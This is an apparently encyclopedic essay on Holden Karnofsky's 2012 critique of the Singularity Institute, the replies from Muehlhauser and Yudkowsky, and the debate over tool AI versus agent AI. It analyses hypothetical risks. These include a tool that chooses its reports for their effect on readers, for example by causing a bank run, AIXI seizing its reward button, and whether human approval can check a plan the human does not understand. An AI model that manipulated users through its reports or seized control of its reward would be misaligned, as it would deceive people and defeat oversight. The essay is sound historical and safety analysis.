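# Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute and the debate over tool AI

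## Why Karnofsky would not recommend the Singularity Institute

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long essay on the web forum LessWrong. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute (SI), a small Californian charity that worked on the dangers of very advanced artificial intelligence, to donors. Luke Muehlhauser, SI's executive director, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher whose ideas the charity was built around, each wrote a formal reply. People mostly remember the exchange for "tool AI", Karnofsky's name for a system that works out plans and shows them to a person, who then decides what to do. But the tool proposal was only one of his three objections, and he also had many criticisms of SI as an organisation. SI became the Machine Intelligence Research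 Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The arm of GiveWell that took an interest in SI became Open Philanthropy, which has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

GiveWell was known for looking for charities with proven, measurable results, mainly in international aid. SI had no such results to measure, since it hoped to prevent a catastrophe that might be decades away. But GiveWell's readers kept asking about SI. The two groups shared an audience of people who wanted to know how to do the most good with their money and were open to unusual answers. GiveWell's short blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010) gave Karnofsky's initial opinion that the risks from AI were enormous and it was a shame that many people laughed at them, but that SI did not look like a strong opportunity for donors. In January 2012 he told a reader that he still held this view.

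By then GiveWell could no longer say that SI was outside its scope. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) complained that choosing focus areas in advance had constrained GiveWell's research, and he announced a new arm that would consider giving opportunities of any form in any sector. GiveWell planned to spend about a quarter of its research time on Labs, and donors had committed at least $1 million to it.

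SI was tiny. Karnofsky (2011) recorded expenses of about $500,000 a year in his notes from a February 2011 interview with Jasen Murray, who ran SI's fellowship programme, and others there. SI had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and was turning the Sequences, his large collection of online essays on rationality, into two books. The staff had no immediate plans for more money, though they thought a project to build a safe AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

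### The argument as Karnofsky understood it

Karnofsky knew of no good short statement of SI's case, so he wrote his own. It goes roughly like this:

1. There is some chance that in the next 20 to 100 years someone will build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
2. The AGI will probably have a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and it will act to make that score as high as possible. (A system that works out which action scores best and then carries it out is an agent.)
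3. Its intelligence will let it reshape the world to suit the utility function, and humans will not be able to stop it.
4. So the utility function had better be "Friendly", Yudkowsky's word for goals that fit what humans want closely enough. A Friendly AGI would change the world for the better, while an Unfriendly one would essentially wipe out humanity.
5. Without great care the function will be Unfriendly, because the things humans value are a tiny subset of the things that are possible.
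6. Someone therefore needs to develop a theory of Friendliness before the first AGI arrives, either to build the machine with it or to pass it on to whoever does.

Karnofsky had accepted much of this in his 2011 interview with SI's staff. He told them that an Unfriendly AI was an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future), and that a Friendly one, if it came first, would be "astronomically beneficial". He doubted that SI's own work would help, but gave his doubts little weight because he knew so little about AI. By May 2012 he had talked at length with SI's supporters and with well-informed sceptics, and he no longer believed his objections were a layman's misunderstandings. He thought SI's arguments were too vague to refute, and wanted it to say which of several possible answers it would defend.

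### Launching without a test

Karnofsky imagined that SI had built an AGI and had a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly. In his scenario, SI believed the argument was airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He still saw a more than 90% chance that switching on the AGI would lead to an outcome about as bad as an Unfriendly AI would bring.

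Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this, but he offered a comparison from a comment by Wei Dai on LessWrong. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still produce security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to use the wrong formal definition of "security". Wei Dai expected AGI safety to be harder to prove, without decades to refine the methods.

Karnofsky thought even this understated the danger. The programmers might fail to capture their intended values in the formal definition, or capture them perfectly and discover that the values themselves are catastrophic. Or the utility function might be fine but the AGI's model of the world flawed, in a way that shows up only after it has made large changes. By SI's own reasoning, a small error in any of these could be fatal. SI's plan allowed no trial before the decisive step, and Karnofsky believed that complex plans in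 general usually fail without feedback loops, his term for trying something, seeing the result and adjusting.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, agreed with nearly all of Objection 1 and pointed out that SI had spent much of its effort showing people that their first 20 solutions fail. He also worried that the AGI's values might change for the worse when it revised its basic picture of what exists. The idea of Friendly AI might even be incoherent, he added, since the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but nothing yet shows that a machine can stably optimise the world for a fixed set of preferences. Still, he thought that not trying to build a Friendly AI was worse, because then an Unfriendly one was almost certain. For a donor, Objection 1 alone means that Friendliness research can reduce the risk only so far, which SI had been saying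 all along. Muehlhauser wrote that it "punts to objection #2", because it counts against SI only if there is a safer approach, and the one Karnofsky named was tool AI.

This logic is mostly right, but Karnofsky found a gap in it. In the comments on Muehlhauser's reply, he said that the safer approach need not be tool AI. It might be something SI had not thought of, or something that only later tools would make possible. If SI was promoting a dangerous approach, any safer one would be enough to support the objection. That is true, though a donor can hardly compare SI's plan with an approach nobody has described yet. Without tool AI, Objection 1 becomes a strong preference for experiment over theory.

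Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, asked how Karnofsky could know in advance, with 90% confidence, that all those careful people would miss something. He argued that human wishes are complicated, but the brain that produces them is finite, and so is the list of traps. Given two hundred years and no penalty for wrong guesses, he would be "pretty relaxed about the outcome". He also suspected that Karnofsky was picturing a caricature in which the team proves some theorem and trusts the proof to keep everyone safe. Yudkowsky thought most of the safety comes from choosing the right thing to prove. If a team only proved that its AI's goals would stay stable, he thought 90% was too low, because most goals that look plausible at first glance would kill everyone.

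This is a good question, and Karnofsky's essay doesn't answer it. Wei Dai's comparison gives a reason to distrust a checked proof, but it doesn't justify a figure of 90% rather than 50%. Yudkowsky's finite list of traps, however, helps only a team that has time to find them all, and his relaxed case allows wrong guesses without consequences. Karnofsky was describing a launch in which the team could not recover from its first wrong guess.

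### Whether the theory would matter at all

In the second of his three objections, Karnofsky argued that SI assumed an AGI must be an agent and had ignored the possibility of a tool. In the third, he asked whether Friendliness theory would be relevant to the AI that people actually build. He called SI's scenario "conjunctive", meaning that it required many separate things to be true, and he thought a sudden jump to AGI was the least likely of them. Computers already beat humans in some domains, and the number of those domains was growing. Specialised programs might keep improving until people could prepare for AGI far better than anyone could in 2012, or until the world had changed so much that the old theory no longer applied.

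Karnofsky had made the point before to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to SI. In a transcript from GiveWell (2011), Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it misbehaved, but conceded that no one knew how long it would be before they might be needed. Karnofsky thought some of SI's work was like trying to design Facebook before the Internet existed.

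Even if AI advanced suddenly, the theory might be unnecessary. Programmers working on Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, or on Apple's assistant Siri had no way to measure intelligence apart from whether the answers were good and helpful. If AGI comes out of the same kind of work, its makers may build in something like Friendliness without treating it as a separate problem. Karnofsky concluded that there was also a more than 90% chance that SI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

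The first figure is conditional on SI's scenario coming true and SI building its machine, while the second is about whether the scenario's concepts will apply at all. From both, Karnofsky concluded that SI's work would most likely have no effect, and that if it did affect the risk of human extinction, it would raise that risk. He had other doubts, including about how soon AGI might come and whether an Unfriendly AI would rather bargain with people than attack them. But he wrote that if those had been his only doubts, he would have found SI's case strong enough to invest in.

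Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky had misread what SI wanted. A Friendly AI team would consist of experts in how mathematical designs affect the things humans care about. Part of their job would be to judge which research was likely to stay relevant, rather than blindly work out one theory for a machine 30 years off. He also said the case for this work did not depend on a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise from ordinary AI to overwhelming superiority. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, because they are easy to copy and modify, but will not necessarily do what people like. Research can improve the odds that they will. He thought it should start now, because the hard mathematical problems may take a long time and the people building AI have little incentive to consider the risks to everyone else.

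That answers the complaint about a sudden jump, at least as a complaint about AI risk in general, but it is less clear that it answers the case against SI. Karnofsky's doubt concerned the last two steps, whether anything a small group could work out in 2012 would still be useful when advanced AI arrived. Muehlhauser responded by describing people who would be good at judging this. A donor would still need a reason to think that SI in particular would have such people.

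### SI as an organisation

Karnofsky knew this part of his critique might look personal. He reasoned that a charity repeating what has worked elsewhere can be judged on its method, but SI was attempting something new, so he had to judge its people.

Karnofsky had read most of SI's enormous published output without finding a clear response to any of his three objections. He took this as a sign of poor general competence in a group that wanted to raise awareness of AI risk. SI's friends would cite Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as endorsers, but Karnofsky could find no statement on record from either that backed SI's specific views, and he suspected from their talks that they disagreed with those views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation across the board, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions.

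Muehlhauser agreed that SI's arguments were often vague and wrote that it was working on this. He also said it was "generally true" that SI lacked impressive endorsements, and that as far as he knew it had not tried very hard to get any.

Karnofsky again raised the issue of feedback loops, and wanted SI to attempt something that outsiders could recognise as hard. In the 2011 interview he had suggested commercial work in harmless areas such as speech recognition or translation. SI's staff were wary because publishing knowledge useful for building AGI might help someone build an Unfriendly one. By 2012 SI had a strategic plan and monthly updates, but beyond things like a new website, Karnofsky still saw no clear goals that people could use to hold SI to account. Muehlhauser replied that commercial products would mostly distract SI from its mission, and that 30-year forecasts give very slow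 feedback.

Karnofsky saw little evidence that SI's people reasoned better than most, though they often wrote as if they did and were setting up a separate group to train others. He had enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with little in them, but he didn't think they proved their author was unusually rational, just as enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player wouldn't prove that the writer could play. He thought successful companies, major awards, clear innovations or wealth would be better evidence, and that SI did not stand out on these measures. He also thought SI's belief in its superior rationality was harmful, because a group that blames disagreement on its critics' poor reasoning has less reason to improve its own arguments.

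Muehlhauser replied that psychologists find that rationality, other things being equal, predicts success in life only weakly. He thought SI's people were more rational than most, but conceded that they had often overestimated themselves and that SI's leaders had at times been "pretty irrational" about running an organisation. Karnofsky wrote back that among people as privileged as SI's supporters, rationality ought to predict success strongly.

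He also could not see how SI's activities matched its goals. Most of its time seemed to go to LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books, and little to AI or theory. Muehlhauser said this was deliberate because SI had to build a movement before it could form a Friendly AI team, which needed at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem.

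Karnofsky also cited the theft of $118,803 from SI in 2009, about 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. He considered it a major failure of hiring or of internal controls, and had seen no satisfactory public account of it. Muehlhauser gave a partial account in his reply, writing that the thieves were two former employees and that SI had won judgments ordering them to repay the full amount and had recovered several thousand dollars so far. He added that at least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly. In the comments below his reply, someone familiar with the board's discussion said the board had disclosed the theft knowing that donors would punish SI for it. A reader who asked about an outside audit learned that SI did not have one and was still hiring a bookkeeper to get the books into a state that an accountant would sign.

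Muehlhauser accepted more of the criticism than he disputed. After reading a draft of the essay, he told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct or ones SI had not answered in clear writing. He was already working on reforms.

### "Even if there's only a tiny chance"

Supporters often told Karnofsky that these problems mattered little because, with the whole human future at stake, even a tiny probability that SI would succeed made it a good investment. Karnofsky considered this a case of Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky's name for a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. If the number is large enough, even a minute probability that the threat is real seems to justify paying, so anyone could get your money by claiming that enough lives are at stake.

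In the comments on his 2010 post, Karnofsky said he would pay to avert even a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. He objected when he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low, and when the only thing keeping his estimate from being lower was that a human brain cannot really assign numbers that small.

Nick Beckstead, who later read a draft of the 2012 essay, objected that you can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it lies above some floor. A voter in a swing state has perhaps one chance in ten million of deciding a presidential election, and nobody thinks that voting there is a case of Pascal's Mugging. An effort with the same chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would lower it by one in a billion on average. With seven billion people alive, that comes to about seven lives, before counting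 future generations. Karnofsky answered that he could not comfortably put SI's chance of success above any floor. He allowed that different conclusions would follow for someone who could put it above 0.01%.

So the dispute came back to the evidence about SI. SI's own people agreed with Karnofsky on the principle. In the 2011 interview, they said that others might invoke Pascal's mugging on their behalf but that they did not. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that SI claimed the probability of a large impact is *not* tiny.

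### Withholding the money

Karnofsky not only declined to recommend SI but thought that, for the time being, withholding money was likely to serve its mission better than giving it, because a charity that has to win back its donors has a reason to improve. He did not want SI to lose all its funding, though. He considered the reduction of existential risk a promising cause, and suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a donor-advised fund with "existential risk" in its name, from which they could recommend grants later. Muehlhauser objected that the charity administering such a fund has no duty to follow the donor's wishes, though he later agreed that the large providers were unlikely to overrule anyone. His better argument was that reforming SI would probably be easier than starting again, because it already had supporters, staff and experience.

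Karnofsky could not promise to read every comment, but he offered to read and carefully consider up to 50,000 words that SI's executive director or a majority of its board had approved as a response. This gave SI a reason to choose its best material. Muehlhauser put forward three pieces totaling only 13,940 words: his own reply, a long comment on SI's recent improvements, and Yudkowsky's essay.

Karnofsky answered in a comment under Muehlhauser's reply that SI had defended itself by broadening its mission. He thought the mission could be to assemble a team to build a Friendly AGI, to develop a theory of Friendliness for others to use, or to do whatever would reduce the risks from AGI. Several of his criticisms were weaker against the third mission. But donors can check a narrow mission by seeing who else does the same work and whether the promised results arrive. A mission as broad as the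 third gives them much less to check, so they have to trust that the organisation is exceptional. Muehlhauser's best evidence for that was the Sequences, Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and SI's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough. Wei Dai asked him what an organisation that met his standard would look like, and how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if SI's donors put their money into funds instead.

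They also disagreed about what to compare SI with. Muehlhauser was writing for people who already thought existential risk mattered more than anything else and were choosing among the few groups working on it. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose conservative estimate was that an existential catastrophe would prevent more than 10^16 future lives. Yudkowsky said that if anyone wanted to compare SI with a charity for rare diseases in cute puppies, he would leave that debate to someone else. Karnofsky wanted to compare SI with every organisation that asks for donations, and he did not accept that the size of the stakes should dominate a donor's choice. He wrote that Muehlhauser had explained how much good it would do to handle AI well, but not how likely a donor was to be able to help.

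## The tool AI proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky had been arguing for tool AI for a year before he published his essay. He first raised the idea with Jaan Tallinn in a phone call on 10 May 2011 and then in emails until 24 June, and they made the whole exchange public (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and suspected that SI's concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would not apply at all to what actually happened. Karnofsky said that if you could design a computer to work out what each possible action would lead to, you could design it to report the results rather than act on them.

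Tallinn worried that a powerful machine might do terrible damage while working out an answer, for example by turning the whole planet into computer hardware. Karnofsky thought this could happen only if the machine was free to rewrite its own code or gather its own resources. He thought prediction might instead develop the way arithmetic did. Once people knew how to make a computer do arithmetic, computers surpassed them almost overnight by following a procedure that people understood.

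### The Google Maps AGI

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. You tell it where you want to go, it shows you a route, and you can ask for a different one, but it doesn't drive your car. On 18 May he sent Tallinn a few lines of pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program, for an AGI that would work like this:

1. The program reads the user's request and turns it into a utility function. Karnofsky assumed a human-level ability to understand what the speaker wants.
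2. It starts going through a fixed list of all possible actions.
3. For each action, a prediction function works out the result, using a fixed set of data larger than any person could process.
4. The utility function gives that result a score.
5. If the score is the highest so far, the program stores the action as the new leader.
6. At the end of the list, the program reports the leading action. It breaks the action into parts and shows what it predicts at different times and under different assumptions.

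No line carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers, and he asked Tallinn which part worried him. Tallinn chose that function and later called it a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. This is fair, since nearly all of the intelligence is in that line. Karnofsky replied that people can predict what an action would do without performing it, so a faster version of the human method should be able to do the same.

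Tallinn's other objections concerned the people who would own such a program. He thought it would be trivial to attach a "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for what to do and then did it. He imagined one that kept requesting the best data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Another obvious step for the owners would be to make the tool stronger by asking it how to improve its own code. If several groups had such tools, each would be under pressure to cut the time its machine spent waiting for a human.

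Karnofsky largely conceded the first of these, agreeing that a master program would probably, though not definitely, turn the tool into a dangerous agent. But he was more worried about a person using the tool to take over the world, and he thought Friendliness research would not help with that, because a greedy owner would ignore it. He was more doubtful about self-improvement. He argued that evolution had shaped human prediction through millions of years of trial and error, which a machine could not easily repeat, so a tool might design superweapons and cure every disease before it could improve its own way of thinking. Tallinn answered that evolution had worked with poor materials and had selected for the survival of genes, so there was probably plenty left to improve. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure from rivals but expected the first reckless owner to win before a long race could develop.

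Karnofsky and Tallinn also disagreed about how an AGI would come about. Tallinn thought the easiest way to build one was to use early versions to develop later ones. Karnofsky said that people had worked out the methods used by most useful superhuman programs, and that few programs had learned their methods from the rules and a goal. He argued that trial and error might work for a chess program, because a computer can simulate a chessboard perfectly, but that general intelligence would seem to need a perfect simulation of the world. His description fit the chess programs of 2011, but it did not stay true for long.

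By late June, Tallinn and Karnofsky had found a disagreement they could put numbers on. Tallinn took Karnofsky to be more than 99% sure that the first AGI would be a tool, and that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to make another kind of AGI. Tallinn gave this less than 10%, and probably less than 1%, partly because it had so many "ands". Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position, since he expected narrower AI to make SI's work irrelevant first. He also pointed out that almost any prediction, including SI's, can be rephrased as a long string of "ands". This is a good reply to Tallinn's point about "ands", but it doesn't show that the tool scenario is likely.

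### The objection as published

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky reduced the distinction between agent and tool AI to two sets of instructions. Both begin by finding the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed data set D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well. If programmers can separate the first step from the second, they can choose which second step to write, and Karnofsky believed they could do this with most or all modern software. Watson, for instance, played as an agent on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its best answers with a score beside each.

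The LessWrong post *Tools versus agents* illustrates the difference with a request to "prevent human suffering". The machine finds one plan that kills everyone and another that cures all diseases and makes everyone young and immortal. If the first plan scores higher, an agent carries it out, whereas a tool shows both plans to a person, who presumably picks the second.

Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to deceive its user. Neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so he considered it a category error to describe the program as "wanting" something. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would gain nothing by hiding the mistake. He distinguished this from Oracle AI, an AI that only answers questions. In the discussions he had seen, an Oracle was either an Unfriendly AI that people had locked in a box, or an AI with a carefully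 built desire to answer helpfully, which might be as hard to build as a Friendly one. His tool had no desires to confine or get right. (One commenter objected that an Oracle had always meant an AI with the goal of answering questions, whether or not anyone put it in a box.)

Karnofsky thought a tool-AGI could help people go on to design a safe agent, since they could examine its reasoning and test any utility function before giving it to a machine that acts. He expected the tool to be so useful for this that earlier work on Friendliness theory would be unnecessary.

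Karnofsky had heard three replies to this, and he answered each:

- **An AGI will come from a program that improves itself, and such a program will be an agent.** He noted that self-improving algorithms had not led to many "explosions" so far. Even if they did, programmers could run a tool through a fixed number of improvements and stop with a better tool.
- **A tool must collect data, which is already a kind of action.** The tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend that people collect more. They could let it do more of this alone as each kind of collection proved safe.
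- **Someone will build an agent to get ahead of everyone else.** A programmer who did this would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed, so why would he slow down to use a theory of Friendliness? Preventing it was a matter for security measures.

Karnofsky was bothered that SI had published practically nothing on why an AGI would have to be an agent. The standard papers took it for granted. Steve Omohundro, in a paper that people often sent Karnofsky, defined an AI as a system with goals that it pursues by acting in the world. Yudkowsky had come closest to an explanation in an old essay, where he argued that even a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this argument vague and thought it failed to explain why software like Google Maps works without goals.

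### Four unsolved problems in one program

Yudkowsky called Karnofsky's proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* makes four main points, the first about who would build such a system. Whether a machine acts or only advises, someone has to give it a model of the world and a way to find the user within that model. Yudkowsky thought a tool and an agent would look much more alike inside than outside, so he would hire mostly the same people to build either. He compared doubting this to thinking that an expert who uses machine learning to sell oranges could not use it to sell bananas.

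Yudkowsky's second point was that the tool sounds safe only because people describe it in English. Karnofsky's program goes through all possible actions, but even Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky would start with A*, a standard search method that extends the most promising partial route first, judging each by its travel time so far plus an estimate of the time remaining. If that is too slow, one can use weighted A*, which multiplies the estimate by a number above one. The search usually finishes sooner, but the route may no longer be the best. With a weight of 1.5 and an estimate that is never too high, a program might return a 150-minute route when the best takes 100 minutes. The route you get then depends on the details of the search as well as on what you asked for.

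A Rubik's Cube is harder because there is no perfect way to measure how far one position is from another, even though a computer knows exactly what every turn will do. Yudkowsky wrote that it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that can solve every position in 20 or fewer. He used this to argue against copying the human method of prediction onto faster hardware. People can't find the 20-move solutions by ordinary planning, and found them by studying the cube's structure and inventing a better method. To outdo humanity, a machine must therefore be able to do original research and write its own code.

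The cube example can also be used against Yudkowsky, because the program that solves the cube is a tool. People wrote it, it prints a list of moves, and it does not need to do any research. Yudkowsky's argument works only for a *general* planner, whose makers cannot work out a method for every problem in advance. But Karnofsky had proposed a general planner, and his "human algorithm in better hardware" does not explain where the new methods would come from.

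Yudkowsky counted four "magical" components in the design, meaning parts nobody had yet explained: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, choosing a plan without trying them all, and explaining the plan to the user. Explaining the plan is harder than it sounds. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommended a pawn move, the true explanation would be a tree of billions of positions. If a machine produced a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, no human might be able to check that the protein would fold as predicted. Users could require plans to be understandable, but the program would then have to choose its words by their effect on the user.

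### When the report changes the result

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show what might follow. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine answers that he will certainly die of it soon. The patient kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Suppose a machine must announce either that a bank is sound or that it will fail. The bank has a 10% chance of failing, and announcing that it is sound would not change this, so that announcement would be right 90% of the time. But if the machine announces that the bank will fail, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails 99% of the time. A machine that chooses the announcement most likely to be accurate would therefore predict failure and probably cause it, without lying or being told to do harm.

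This applies to any tool that chooses its report by predicting what will happen after people read it. It also applies to a tool whose makers keep adjusting it so that more of its published forecasts come true, because a run on the bank would count as a success. It doesn't apply to a tool that predicts what would happen if nobody saw the report and prints the answer by a fixed rule. That tool would give the bank a 10% chance of failing. A LessWrong commenter suggested a similar design, in which the machine would calculate everything as if it were about to hand over a blank sheet of paper.

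As written, Karnofsky's pseudocode also avoids this problem because it searches for the best action, not the best thing to say. Whether it stays safe depends on the report function. A map of a route needs no clever explanation, but a plan beyond human understanding may need one, and a program that chooses explanations by what they will lead the reader to believe is also searching for the best thing to say. This is the best argument in Yudkowsky's reply. Karnofsky had seen no reason to expect deception from step 2, and this argument gives one. It doesn't prove that every powerful tool would manipulate people, and Yudkowsky himself said that no particular failure was certain.

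### Whether anyone else had thought of it

Yudkowsky's third point in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* answered the complaint that SI had ignored tool AI. He listed people who had thought about the future of AI and not settled on tool AI as the answer, including the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge humans with AIs. The leading textbook had three and a half pages on AI risk and did not offer tool AI as the obvious solution. Yudkowsky argued that SI was hardly negligent for not discussing one proposal out of so many.

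He also denied that software normally makes suggestions. Your computer moves things around in memory and your car changes its fuel mix without your approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. We notice the programs that seek our input, but human advice usually takes too much time or effort, or adds too little. These examples don't strictly refute Karnofsky's claim that nearly all software *can* run as a tool, since a trading program could show its orders to a person first. But the opportunity would be gone by the time the person had read them, which is the pressure Tallinn had described.

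Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had answered a different proposal. Some took a tool to mean a program for one limited kind of problem, like Google Maps, which has no model of its user and so cannot manipulate them. Others replied, correctly, that Karnofsky had told Tallinn his tool was not necessarily narrow. A better complaint was that Karnofsky had asked SI to look into tools as a safer approach, and Yudkowsky's list of famous researchers only explained why it had not already done so. Most of those researchers had not thought of Friendly AI either, and SI worked on that anyway. Another commenter named two experts, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, who thought tool AI was the most likely approach. Yudkowsky's third point therefore answers the charge of negligence but gives little evidence about whether tools are safer.

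### The argument over AIXI

Karnofsky wanted something more precise to argue about and chose AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-seeking agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly. Yudkowsky had praised Hutter for defining AIXI clearly enough that Hutter could be shown it would kill its users and seize control of its reward button.

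In the comments under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Karnofsky described how to use a practical approximation of AIXI as a tool:

1. Compute the best policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation.
2. Print the policy in a form that people can read, and answer their questions about its effects. The routines for this would be fixed and have no utility function.
3. Inspect the policy. If it looks destructive, change the program, for instance by giving it a different utility function, and try again.
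4. Implement the policy by some means other than AIXI.

People would repeat this until they trusted the results, and only then automate more of it. Karnofsky claimed this was better than developing a theory of Friendliness before a working AGI existed, because people could learn from experiments.

Yudkowsky replied that the procedure fails at the first step. You can set AIXI to maximise a signal from its sensors, but not to bring about something in the outside world, because nobody knows how the programs inside it represent that world. He said nobody had worked out how to specify, even with unlimited computing power, a system of this kind with the goal of making a simple moving pattern in a toy universe. Printing the plan fails for a related reason, since AIXI's plans are bare outputs with no human concepts in them to translate.

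Even asking about a plan's effects is difficult, since every action has countless effects and you only want to hear about the ones that matter to you. A machine might offer to free up a lot of computer storage without mentioning that this would overwrite everyone's music. It would have to know that people value music to recognize that this effect was worth mentioning.

This rules out AIXI as a tool, and Karnofsky didn't defend it, since he had chosen it for its precision and wasn't recommending it. He replied that ordinary programmers deal with both problems all the time. Google Maps has limited inputs and doesn't think as we do, yet it makes good predictions about real roads and has a display that people understand. He asked why this would stop working for an AGI, and why proving safety in advance would work better.

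Yudkowsky disliked the argument from Google Maps. The winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, was a blend of 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a particular film. He called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the past cases that suit it. The economist Robin Hanson compared AI to the farming and industrial revolutions, and Kurzweil compared it to the steady improvement of computer chips. Yudkowsky preferred to take a particular design and ask what it would do. He planned to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers, but expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty.

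Karnofsky guessed that the Netflix team did have good ways of seeing why their program made its recommendations. He asked SI for detailed examples of existing software where the tool approach had failed and something like advance proof had been necessary. A commenter offered cryptography and the space shuttle's navigation software. Another replied, much as Wei Dai had, that such proofs can fail in practice, for example because a real computer leaks secret information through heat or timing.

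Yudkowsky was right that a good map display is weak evidence that a superhuman plan can be made readable. But he had also been asked why theory should do better than experiment, and showing that AIXI makes a bad tool doesn't answer that question.

### The seventh team and the human in the middle

In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser wrote that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. He acknowledged that Karnofsky had not claimed that tools alone would make everyone safe. He added that a Friendly AI team might well use tools in its own research if it could find a safe way to do so.

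The seventh team is a serious problem for anyone who wants to stop at tools. Whether it helps SI's case is less clear, because Karnofsky had already said that a team reckless enough to launch an agent would not bother with a theory of Friendliness. Tallinn had argued in 2011 that Friendliness research could help by making it more likely that someone would build a Friendly AI first. But SI or a similar group would then have to finish before less careful teams, and Karnofsky had little reason to think it would.

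Yudkowsky's last point was that comparing the risks of tools and agents, and of programs that can and cannot modify themselves, requires full-time specialists, just as banks employ trained people to price interest-rate options. Karnofsky had suggested that a narrow "philosopher AI" might do SI's thinking for it. Yudkowsky replied that building one might be as hard as building a Friendly AI, since you could ask it which AI to build. His arguments make a reasonable case for having such specialists somewhere.

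Yudkowsky wanted the specialists to understand "what exactly gets accomplished by having the plans routed through a human". He wrote that he had thought about this a good deal but had not made much progress on saying it precisely. Karnofsky's proposal depends on the answer. If a person can follow a plan, his approval is a real check, and a tool is safer than an agent for the reason Karnofsky gave, but if he has to take the plan on trust, his approval adds little. Neither man said how to tell whether a user understood a plan or was merely trusting it when the machine was much cleverer than he was.

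## What changed at MIRI and at Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky had hoped that SI would accept his criticisms and be a better organisation in a few years. It did improve, but many of the reforms were under way before he published his essay. SI had hired Muehlhauser as a researcher in September 2011 and made him executive director that November. In the comments under Karnofsky's essay, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since he arrived. Before then, SI had no strategic plan or usable donor database, it had ignored its accountant's recommendations, and its staff had kept no record of how they spent their time. By May 2012 it had a board-approved plan and a working database, and it expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers that year than in all its earlier years combined. Muehlhauser thought this showed only that SI was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function", not that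 it looked great.

Yudkowsky replied that none of this could have happened on the funding of previous years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, noting that a list of the research problems SI was working on had taken him 16 hours to write. More expensive items, such as the new website, cost less than things SI had already paid for, including apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows. Yudkowsky answered that it cost money to employ the people who made the improvements, and to keep "trying things until something worked". Muehlhauser pointed out that most of the reforms came directly from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he had phoned SI's advisers, most of them said that nobody from SI had ever asked them for advice. He thought SI had lacked "general rationality" more than money, which was close to Karnofsky's criticism.

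Yudkowsky then explained that he had meant something narrower. He had known he couldn't run the organisation, and the people he hoped would run it had not managed to either. SI had lasted long enough to find Muehlhauser only because donors kept giving. This is a fair point against Karnofsky's advice to withhold money, since a charity that closes cannot reform. But donors had supported SI for about 11 years without getting a strategic plan, so steady funding had not given it much reason to improve.

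### From SI to MIRI

SI made larger changes over the next year. It helped launch the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate charity that teaches reasoning skills. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser wrote that he wanted CFAR partly because SI's people needed to become more rational. At the end of 2012 Singularity University, an unrelated organisation, took over the Singularity Summit, and in January 2013 SI became MIRI. Muehlhauser also moved MIRI's focus from strategy to mathematical research.

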